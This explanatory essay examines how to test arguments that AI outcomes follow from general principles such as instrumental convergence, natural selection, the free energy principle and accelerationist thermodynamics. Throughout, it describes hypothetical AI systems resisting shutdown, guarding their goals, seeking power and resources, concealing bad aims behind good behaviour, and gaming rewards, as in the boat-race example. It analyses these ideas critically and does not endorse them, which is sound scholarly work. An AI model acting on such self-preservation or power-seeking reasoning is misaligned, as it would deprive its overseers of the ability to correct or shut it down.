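# How to judge arguments that AI outcomes follow from selection, thermodynamics or optimisation principles

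## General principles and the AI outcomes drawn from them

Several well-known forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) start from a general claim about a very wide class of things, such as everything that pursues a goal, every population in which some members leave more copies than others, or all matter with energy flowing through it. From that claim, they draw conclusions about what AI systems will do and what will happen to the people who live alongside them. Some predict catastrophe, while others predict a larger and more intelligent civilisation.

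Arguing from general principles seems to avoid a real difficulty: nobody knows how the advanced AI systems of the future will work inside. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) responds to this difficulty with examples from the history of science. People predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and biologists developed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. He reasons that if natural selection applies to AI, we can foresee some basic traits of future systems without seeing their design.

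### Principle, linking assumption, outcome

Every argument of this kind starts from a general principle, which its author takes to hold for a very wide class of systems, and ends in a predicted outcome for AI. It also depends on one or more linking assumptions, which are further claims about real AI systems. Without them, the principle would give no prediction about those systems.

Similarly, someone might predict that the bedroom will be the warmest room tonight because warm air rises, the bedroom is upstairs and its door is open. The physics is sound, but the prediction fails if somebody has shut the door.

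Arguments about AI often leave out the linking assumption, the equivalent of the door. Pessimists commonly claim that training on many different tasks will teach an AI model to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks this reasoning "masks many hidden assumptions", including that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal. The general principle, that power is useful for many purposes, could be true whether or not models pursue such a goal.

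### Four patterns of argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, in print 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to improve themselves, to protect themselves and their goals, and to acquire resources. Omohundro's stock example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It cannot play if it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has reason to prevent it. He concludes that giving a system a harmless goal does not make the system harmless, and that designers will have to take great care. The reasoning is meant to be very general, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) applies it to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. Philosophers call the underlying principle instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. The main assumption needed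 to apply this principle to AI is that AI systems will have goals and the ability to pursue them, as a philosophical review, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), points out.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. To apply this to AI, he assumes that competition between companies and between armed forces will determine which AI systems spread more than designers' intentions will. He expects an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" to generally outperform one instructed "don't break the law", because it has more options. He predicts that the most influential AI systems will be selfish and that humanity could lose control of its future.

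The neuroscientist Karl Friston originated the free energy principle. According to the principle, anything that persists as a distinct object in a changing world can be described as holding an implicit model of its surroundings and keeping its observations in line with that model. Variational free energy measures how badly the model accounts for those observations. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) apply the principle to AI in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*. They assume that engineers can build machines on the same principle and that large intelligences form from networks of smaller ones, as a brain does from neurons. They foresee an "ecosystem" of natural and artificial intelligence in which people are integral participants, rather than the single powerful machine of popular accounts.

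Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that formed online in 2022 and calls for unrestricted technological progress, especially in AI. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from a thermodynamic idea called dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to settle into forms whose history involved absorbing and giving off a lot of energy. In the movement's reading, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. (Free energy here means energy available to do work, not Friston's quantity of the same name.) The movement links this principle to AI by assuming that intelligence is a faster version of the same process and that competitive markets are a form of intelligence. It predicts a succession of "greater and smarter civilizations" that spread beyond the solar system.

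### One principle, opposite forecasts

Hendrycks and the accelerationists both use selection in their arguments, and the accelerationists treat evolution as a special case of their thermodynamic principle. Both cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Fitness here is the expected rate at which copies of a variant appear or survive in a given environment. Under Fisher's theorem, the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster their average fitness rises.

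Suppose two kinds of AI assistant are equally common, and each month one new copy replaces each copy of kind A, and three replace each copy of kind B. The average is two new copies per assistant. After a month, B makes up three quarters of the population and the average has risen to 2.5. If every assistant had left two copies, the average would have stayed at two. The arithmetic is the same whether B spreads because it is more helpful or because it is better at flattering its users.

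Hendrycks takes the theorem as a reason to expect many different AI agents, in populations that adapt quickly and tend to spread. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* uses it to argue against regulation, on the grounds that rules from above reduce variety and so slow progress. Their practical advice is therefore opposite. Hendrycks thinks unprecedented global coordination could thwart the selection he fears, while *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* treats top-down control as self-defeating in the long run.

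The two sides differ in their linking assumptions. Hendrycks takes the competitors to be AI agents, with humans among the losers, while the accelerationists take them to be mostly companies, states and other large groups, whose contest benefits civilisation as a whole. The two sides also differ in values. The accelerationists profess no particular allegiance to biological life, so they could regard a civilisation of machines as a success, while Hendrycks could regard it as a catastrophe.

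### Possible, favoured, inevitable

The conclusions also differ in strength. The weakest is that an outcome is possible, and such a claim can include a probability. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments for catastrophe as attempts to show that it is plausible, not to prove it, and they cite the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that an AI catastrophe by 2070 is more than 10% likely.

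A tendency claim is that some pressure pushes towards an outcome, other things being equal. For example, an open jar of jam tends to draw wasps, and that remains true even if somebody screws the lid on and no wasps come. An inevitability claim is stronger, because it means the outcome will occur whatever people can feasibly do, just as the tide will come in tonight whatever anyone on the beach does. The difference matters when judging whether a claim is falsifiable, that is, whether any possible observation would count against it.

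Writers move between these strengths of claim, sometimes within one text. Omohundro's abstract defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and he repeated the qualification in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). But in a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thought it hopeless to try to prevent it. Friston and colleagues write of the "inevitable existence of agency" in physical worlds like ours, but say only that the future of AI "may end up being" a distributed network.

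The accelerationist texts vary in the same way. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls higher intelligence "statistically favored", which describes a tendency. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". Hendrycks hedges more consistently, writing about what "could" or will "likely" happen, and he devotes a good part of his paper to countermeasures.

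Amodei rejects the argument from first principles that dangerous AI behaviour is inevitable, "or even probable". He accepts that it is a real risk, because training models is unpredictable and can go wrong in many ways.

### Optimisation, selection and training

Three words recur in all these arguments, and each names a different process. To optimise is to search for the option that scores best on some measure, as a driver does when comparing routes to find the quickest. Writers also stretch the word to cover things that do no obvious searching. The e/acc manifesto, for example, describes the universe as "an optimization process".

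Selection is a process in which some variants become more common because of their traits, without anyone needing to choose the overall result. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Chrome gained features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, more people downloaded it, and competitors imitated it, while Internet Explorer lost its users and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Users chose browsers for their own reasons, and together their choices changed the mix of browsers in use.

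Training works on a single system. Developers run the system, score what it does, adjust its internal settings slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeat this many times. Unlike in the browser market, somebody has written down the measure used for scoring. That measure may still reward something other than what the developers hoped for, as the training of language models shows.

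### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers feed it an enormous collection of human writing and have it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every candidate, and its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. To predict text well, a model has to learn grammar, facts and styles of reasoning and, according to Amodei, a vast range of humanlike motivations or "personas".

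After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The later stages, together known as post-training, train it to do both. Developers commonly start by training the model to imitate examples of good responses, then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, as Bales and colleagues explain, the designer does not specify how to carry out the task. The system attempts the task and receives a reward, a score for how well it did, and the training process modifies the system to do better next time.

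The reward can come from several sources. In the early work, people compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that human data was the only workable source until better models made far cheaper artificial data possible. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes one method that uses artificial data. A model first criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and trains on the revisions. An AI system then compares pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model on those comparisons. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result directly and base the reward on that.

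These later stages have become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

A system can earn a high reward without doing what its developers intended. Bales and colleagues describe a system that developers trained to win a boat-racing video game, with in-game points as the reward. The system learned to steer the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely without winning the race.

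### "As if" and "aims to"

The training record shows that the boat behaved as if it were maximising points, but not that it wanted points. Saying that a system behaves as if it minimises or maximises some quantity summarises what it does. The claim that it aims to do so also means that something inside the system represents the target and guides its choices towards it.

Water runs downhill as if it were trying to reach the lowest point in the landscape, but it will collect in a hollow on the way. A walker aiming for the valley floor will climb out of the hollow, even though that means going uphill for a while. Their behaviour differs only when there is an obstacle. An as-if description that fits every case seen so far may therefore predict a new case poorly, whereas an observer who knew that a system had a real aim could predict that it would look for another route when blocked.

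As-if language appears in all four patterns. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro cited a theorem from economics that an agent must "behave as if" it maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of its results) or be open to exploitation. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Hendrycks compares AI systems to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does this without a plan, and he writes that AI systems likewise need not "intend to maximize their fitness" for selection to make them act as though they did.

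Friston and colleagues take the as-if reading furthest. They say one can describe everything that exists as engaging in inference, even a rock, whose interior "knows" that its surroundings are below the melting point of rock, but they add that rocks are not agents. The accelerationists put the "will of the universe" in quotation marks.

The same distinction applies to language models. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a trained model will often act as if it were maximising reward. It may do so because it predicts what the grader will reward and acts on that prediction, or because it has acquired habits that happened to score well. A model that later finds a way to alter its score without doing the task has a reason to use it only if it aims at the score.

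## What makes such an argument testable or untestable

An argument can start from respectable physics or biology and still make no prediction that anyone could check. The best-known way to tell testable arguments from untestable ones comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture about what separates science from its imitations. One of his examples was the theory of Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both equally well: the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory could not explain.

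Einstein's theory of gravity was testable. It implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs of an eclipse. If photographs of the 1919 eclipse had shown no shift, they would have counted against the theory.

Popper concluded that a scientific theory must forbid something, and that the more it forbids, the better. A successful prediction supports the theory only if it could have failed, and people should agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Popper thought untestable ideas could still have value. He believed that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths, and that Adler, whose psychology he considered untestable, had seen some things correctly.

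Testability also comes in degrees. The claim "Some future AI system will resist being switched off" is almost impossible to refute, because a disobedient system could still appear after any number of obedient ones. "Any AI system that can plan a week ahead will resist in at least half of trials" is much easier to test, because a single such system that resists less often would refute it.

### Who takes the blame for a failed prediction

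The French physicist Pierre Duhem saw that refuting a hypothesis is difficult because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, a hypothesis predicts something only when combined with other beliefs, for instance about how the instruments work. In Gillies's logical formulation, if a theory T and further assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then T and A cannot both be true, but we cannot tell by logic alone which of them is false.

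Blaming an assumption is sometimes the right thing to do. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit did not fit either, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. In both cases astronomers could test the new assumption because they could work out where to look for the planet.

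In arguments about AI, defenders of a general principle can blame a failed prediction on the assumptions linking the principle to a particular system. Suppose somebody predicts that an AI agent will resist being switched off, because survival helps with nearly any goal, but the agent shuts down without resisting. A defender can reply that this agent had no lasting goal, or did not understand that it was about to be switched off.

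An example with invented numbers shows how far that reply is reasonable. Suppose a reader gives the general principle a 95% chance of being true and the linking assumption a 60% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that both are true is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. Suppose also that the agent resists if and only if both are true. If it fails to resist, only the other 43% remains possible. The principle is true in 38 of those 43 points (0.95 × 0.40), so its probability falls only to 88%. The linking assumption is true in 3 of them (0.05 × 0.60), so its probability falls to 7%.

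The defender may therefore keep the principle almost intact, but can no longer use it to support the forecast for agents of this kind.

### Theorems and definitions

Observation cannot refute a theorem, because a theorem only states what follows if certain conditions hold. Sober, a philosopher of biology, makes this point about biological models, using Ronald Fisher's account of the sex ratio as an example. Fisher assumed that mating is random and that parents have different, heritable tendencies to produce sons or daughters. If females are scarce, a daughter will on average have more offspring than a son. Parents who produce more daughters then have more grandchildren, and the scarcity shrinks until the sexes are equally common.

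Observations can test the model, meaning Fisher's theorem together with the claim that a particular population meets its conditions. A wasp species with far more females than males shows that one of those conditions does not hold there, not that the theorem is wrong. Researchers can then check the theorem's short list of conditions to find which one fails. In some parasitic wasps, for example, brothers and sisters mate where they hatch, so mating is not random. Likewise, a theorem about ideal agents applies to a trained AI system only if that system is close enough to an ideal agent.

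Observations can't refute a definition either. With a loose enough definition of "utility", for instance, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Some unfalsifiable principles are still better than others. Physicists describe motion with the principle of least action, under which a moving body takes the path that minimises a quantity called the action. In an essay on whether the free energy principle has a similar status, Beren invents a competitor, the "Principle of Prime Action", which requires the action to be a prime number. For any observed motion, somebody could construct a formula that satisfies either principle. But least action generally needs only simple formulas, and it has helped physicists make discoveries for centuries. Beren adds that even when a principle can't be tested empirically, whether a real system meets its conditions can be.

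### "Survival of the fittest"

Biologists have already had this dispute. Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest, and critics asked who the fittest were. If they are defined as the organisms that leave the most offspring, the principle is merely true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* notes that biologists often invited this criticism by defining fitness that way.

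The usual reply is that fitness is a propensity, a built-in tendency that may not show itself. Mills and Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, gave an early version. Just as a wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, a healthy rabbit may be very fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds. On this view, higher fitness makes more offspring probable but not certain, so the principle is no longer empty.

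The reply has its own problems, because average offspring numbers are not enough to measure the propensity. Suppose every member of line A leaves two offspring each year, every member of line B leaves one in odd years and three in even years, and parents die after reproducing. Both lines average two offspring per parent, but after four years one founder of line A has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 living descendants, while one founder of line B has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9.

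The philosopher Robert Brandon therefore defined fitness as the expected number of offspring minus a correction that depends on how much that number varies. He conceded that nobody can specify the correction before knowing the details of the case, which leaves room to choose one that makes the theory fit the outcome. Pence and Ramsey later proposed using the long-run growth rate instead, which here is 2 a year for line A and about 1.73 (the square root of 3) for line B.

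Popper argued in 1974 that the theory of natural selection was a "metaphysical research programme", a useful guide for biologists but hardly testable. *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) quotes his example of finding only three species of bacteria on Mars. Darwinists would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, and they would give the same explanation if we found one species or none.

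In 1978 Popper announced that he had changed his mind about whether the theory of natural selection is testable. *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) argues that his view had not changed in substance, and Dolbeault agrees. Popper had made the theory testable by narrowing it to exclude sexual selection, the spread of traits that help to win mates. This narrow form was false, since known cases of sexual selection contradict it. He thought the broad form, which biologists use, was as hard to test as before.

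Writers on AI also have to choose how broadly to define their terms. The claim that AI systems seek power could turn out to be wrong if "power" means control over money and computers, but not if it means any influence over anything.

### Bluebirds and wasps

By the 1970s few biologists doubted natural selection, but some thought their colleagues used it too freely. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked the habit of explaining each feature of an organism as the best available design. They complained that when one such explanation failed, its author usually replaced it with another of the same kind.

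One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was an experiment by Barash, who put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were out foraging. He did this once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their mates the first time, but much less the next two times. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before the eggs appear. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the dummy from the first time. Barash could have tested this by showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

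Morton and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a related species, and the males never attacked their mates. They suggested that replacement females might be scarce in this species, so a male that lost his mate through aggression might not find another, and concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it "cannot fail in careful study".

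Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, thought adaptationism could fail a test if people first stated how strong a claim they were making. The weakest claim is that selection played some role in the evolution of a trait. A stronger one is that selection was an important cause, and the strongest is that selection alone is enough to explain the trait, which is the best of the available options. In a small population, selection can play a role and still hardly matter. If *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the disadvantage of the less fit variant, chance has much more influence than selection when 2*Ns* is far below 1. In an effective population of 100 animals with a disadvantage of one in ten thousand, 2*Ns* is 0.02, so chance dominates.

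Orzack and Sober used optimality models to test the strongest claim. These models calculate what an organism would do if selection were the only important influence. Orzack and Sober wanted to check the models' numerical predictions as well as the predicted direction, using a statistical standard fixed in advance. Without such a standard, biologists had described the same data on wasp sex ratios as showing either "incredible precision" or "a great deal of scatter". Orzack and Sober also wanted to check whether individuals fitted the model equally well, since a good average fit can hide large differences between them.

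They found only two sets of studies that met both demands. The first was on digger wasps, whose females can either dig a nest or enter another female's. In New Hampshire, the mix of the two behaviours matched the model's prediction and did not differ significantly between individuals, which supports the strongest claim. The model failed for a population in Michigan. The other set covered 12 strains of a parasitic wasp. The models mostly predicted the direction of the sex ratio correctly, but not the numbers. The data therefore showed that selection was important there, but not that it was enough on its own.

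Orzack and Sober proposed settling whether most traits are optimal by counting studies. If 45 of 50 well-designed studies found that a trait was optimal, they would accept that most traits are. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, call both the hypothesis and the method seriously flawed. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, replies that biologists seldom use optimality models to claim that selection was the only important influence, and often claim only that a model correctly describes selection's role.

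The same distinction applies to AI. Companies keep some models and drop others, so selection plays some role. Hendrycks's forecast of selfish AI depends on selection being an important cause. Anyone who calls that outcome inevitable would have to show that selection overwhelms every other influence, including people's efforts to prevent it.

### Four ways to escape the evidence

The simplest way to make an argument untestable is to use terms that fit any outcome, as Adler did. An accelerationist who counts an economic boom as progress, and a crash as making room for more progress, makes no prediction about the economy.

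An argument can also become untestable if its proponents leave a quantity open and choose its value after seeing the result. Morton and colleagues had not measured how scarce replacement females were when they used scarcity to explain their bluebirds' behaviour. Omohundro's claim that AI systems will have certain drives "unless explicitly counteracted" carries a similar risk. If a system shows no such drive, a defender can say that its training must have counteracted it. The claim becomes testable once somebody specifies which kinds of training count as counteracting a drive, and how strong they have to be.

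An argument can also be hard to test because it gives no date. A forecast that something will happen "sooner or later" can never be shown wrong, whether it predicts catastrophe or a civilisation among the stars, because there is always more time for it to come true.

The last way to make an argument untestable is to count contrary evidence as support. Popper recalled admirers of Marx and Freud who attributed their critics' doubts to class interest or repression, and so treated disagreement as further confirmation. In the AI debate, someone may take a model's good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding its real aims.

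A model with bad aims might well hide them, so the suspicion is not absurd, but good and bad behaviour cannot both be evidence for it. Suppose an observer initially thinks it 20% likely that a model is concealing bad aims, and that a concealing model would behave well in 95% of tests and an honest one in 99%. One good result lowers the suspicion slightly, to 19%, while one bad result raises it to 56%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the original 20%, so an observer who believes that good behaviour should raise the suspicion must also accept that bad behaviour should lower it.

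### Surviving a test is weaker than gaining support

A claim can avoid all four escapes, pass its test and still gain nothing, because a rival predicted the result at least as well. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 30 of 100 trials. One hypothesis is that it wants to survive, and predicts resistance in 35% of trials. A rival is that it misreads its instructions, and predicts 30%. (The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the trials are independent.)

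The result does not refute the survival hypothesis. If the true rate were 35%, 100 trials would produce 30 or fewer cases of resistance about 17% of the time. To see whether the result supports the hypothesis, we need the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Exactly 30 cases have a probability of about 4.9% if the rate is 35%, and about 8.7% if it is 30%. The same answer comes from

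(0.35 ÷ 0.30)³⁰ × (0.65 ÷ 0.70)⁷⁰ ≈ 0.57.

A ratio below 1 favours the rival. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the survival hypothesis a probability of about 36%. With 300 cases in 1,000 trials, the odds would be about 280 to 1 against the survival hypothesis. An experiment could therefore count against the prediction even if the headline "model resists shutdown, as predicted" described the result accurately.

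The result depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. Against a hypothesis that resistance occurs in only 5% of trials, the same 30 cases would favour the survival hypothesis by a factor of more than ten trillion.

A vague hypothesis can also fit the evidence less well than a precise one that is slightly off. Suppose a third hypothesis is only that the model will resist at some rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. No result could refute it, but it gives each of the 101 possible counts a probability of only about 1%. The observed count is about five times as probable under the survival hypothesis, even though that hypothesis was five points off.

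According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, the biologists Baum and Donoghue have proposed the same measure, comparing how likely a trait was to evolve through selection for a given role with how likely it was to evolve without that selection. In The Transmitter's *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, the neuroscientist Stephanie Palmer describes how hostile reviewers taught her to make a similar comparison. Her team had found that cells in the retina carried close to the theoretical maximum of information about what would come next, and declared success. She then realised that a standard textbook model of those cells might do equally well. She tested the model and it fell short, which made the finding much easier to publish.

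### When "no sign of it yet" is evidence

When people dismiss a forecast because nothing of the kind has happened so far, whether they are right depends on how likely that absence would be if the forecast were true. Someone who caught measles yesterday would have no rash today, so the lack of a rash is little evidence that they didn't catch it. Three weeks without a rash would be much stronger evidence that they weren't infected.

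Suppose a test detects a dangerous tendency in an AI model 90% of the time when it is present, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which is strong evidence that the tendency is absent. If the test detects it only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 and a clean result is very weak evidence. Clean results from twenty such tests would bring the ratio down to about 0.36 if the tests were independent. If all twenty miss the tendency for the same reason, they might provide no more evidence than one.

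The same reasoning applies to timing. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 50% chance of happening within fifty years, spread evenly, and a rival says it will never happen. Ten years without the outcome have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, and fifty have a ratio of 0.5. If the forecast applies only to systems much more capable than today's, the years before such systems exist have a ratio of 1 and are no evidence either way. The forecaster then needs to say how to recognise those systems when they arrive. Otherwise, the forecaster can dismiss any system that behaves well as not capable enough.

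### Four questions to ask

These four questions apply to any argument from a general principle to a future with AI, whether it predicts disaster or progress:

1. What does the argument forbid? There should be some possible observation that its defenders would accept as a failure, and they should name it before anyone looks.
2. Which linking assumptions carry the prediction? A failure will usually fall on them, so they need evidence of their own.
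3. What do rivals predict? An observation supports the argument only if it was more probable on that argument than on a serious alternative.
4. By when? The answer can be a date or a measurable level of capability.

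## Basic AI drives and the assumption of a goal-directed agent

In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He argues that such a system will have several drives once it is powerful enough to foresee the effects of its actions.

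### The drives one by one

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. Most actions help a system once, but a change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. A chess program that found a faster way to search for moves would play better in every later game. Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-improvement would stop a capable system for long, because it would treat them as problems to solve. If it could not edit its own code, it might build a second program that included the improvements.

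Self-modification is also risky for the system, because a mistake that altered its goals would last as long as an improvement would. The system therefore has reason to study itself and clarify its goals first. A robot that plays both chess and checkers, for example, has to decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other. Omohundro expects such systems to express their preferences as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

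He then argues that they will want to be rational in the economist's sense. A system whose preferences conflict can waste resources without gaining anything by its own standards. Competitors in a market or an ecosystem exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but a system that inspects its own design, he says, would look for every possible weakness and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. In the limit, it would be an expected utility maximiser.

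Such a system would guard its utility function. If a book-loving agent let an arsonist give it the goal of burning books, it would go on to destroy what it now values. Omohundro allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its goals and lets rivals see it, because the threat might deter them. The system would also protect its measure of success from corruption, provided its designers had stated the goal well. A robot gains nothing by changing the number in its "games won" register if its goal is to win games, but it does if its goal is a high number in the register.

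The last drives are to protect itself, as in the chess robot example, and to acquire resources. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more space, time, matter and energy, and the definition gives the system no reason to care whom it takes them from.

### Bostrom's thesis in four steps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), turned this reasoning into a general thesis and gave it the name instrumental convergence. He paired it with a claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so that a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. His argument runs roughly as follows:

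1. An intelligent agent has final goals and is good at working out what would serve them.
2. Some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations. They are survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.
3. The more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. Therefore many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

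Bostrom qualifies most of the items in step 2. An agent may change its goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need more intelligence of its own. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. Resources are worth gathering only if the agent can get and use them without too much effort.

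But he thinks even a modest goal could lead an agent with no serious rivals to gather resources without limit. A maximiser whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to check that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but even a tiny gain is worth having if the agent has no better use for the resources.

### From useful to catastrophic

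Bostrom's steps 2 and 4 are different claims, and a forecast of catastrophe needs something stronger than either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them:

- Goal realisation: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

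Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. Yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek control over all of humanity, and Thorstad thinks that is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

An agent may also forgo something useful because the downsides of pursuing it outweigh the benefits. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow remarks that being a billionaire might well help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply already assumes something about the superintelligence's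 desires.

The general reasoning of Omohundro and Bostrom supports goal realisation well, but it supports goal pursuit only for agents whose other values and costs do not outweigh the gain. To argue for catastrophic goal pursuit, Bostrom relies on agents like the pi calculator, which has no other values to hold it back. The linking assumption is therefore that real systems will have goals of that kind, or will care about their goals far more than they care about people.

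Defenders of this assumption commonly point out that training often instils the wrong goals. Thorstad agrees that it does. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would also have a wrong goal, and nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. Thorstad finds that the known examples, many of which involve very simple systems, show goals that are somewhat wrong, but not nearly wrong enough for catastrophe.

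Thorstad also discusses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such models take instructions less literally than Russell's machine does, but much weaker evidence about what they would do, since a model with bad aims would probably have given the same answer.

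Thorstad judges that the best-known formal results on power also fail to establish catastrophic goal pursuit, because they mainly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. But he may be asking for more than the pessimists need. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about "a wide range" of agents, while in the version of the argument he takes from Carlsmith, the claim is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. That could be true even if most systems never do, just as bank robberies happen although most people never rob a bank. On that reading, the forecast depends on how rare the dangerous systems are and how well everyone else can stop them, and neither can be inferred from a principle about agents in general.

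### What an agent with random desires would do

Bostrom's thesis is supposed to hold even when we know almost nothing about an agent's final goals. Gallow took this literally and imagined a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each complete way the world could be gets a number for how much Sia likes it. These numbers are independent and all have the same expected value. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

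Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer A to B or B to A, for any two options A and B. With three or more options, however, some are more likely than others to be Sia's favourite, and Gallow found three biases.

Sia is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. If an option leads for certain to one world, its expected utility is a single random number. If it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability, its expected utility is the average of four random numbers, which tends to lie closer to the middle. When the numbers follow a bell curve, the spread is proportional to √(Σ*p*²), where the *p*s are the probabilities of the worlds. This is 1 for the certain option and √(4 × 1/16) = ½ for the uncertain one. The option with the wider spread is more often the best available, and more often the worst. The bias can be mild. In Gallow's illustration with three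 options, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and choose freely between two prizes, or swap them for new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping them lets Sia take the better of two outcomes, while swapping allows only one. If the values Sia places on these three outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

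Finally, Sia favours moves that allow more choices later. Suppose five prizes are offered, one a day, and taking one ends the game. The first prize has a one in five chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia has an 80% chance of waiting on the first day.

Gallow shows that this last bias can lead an agent to risk its life, even though it sounds like a desire to survive. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so Sia will probably play if it picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

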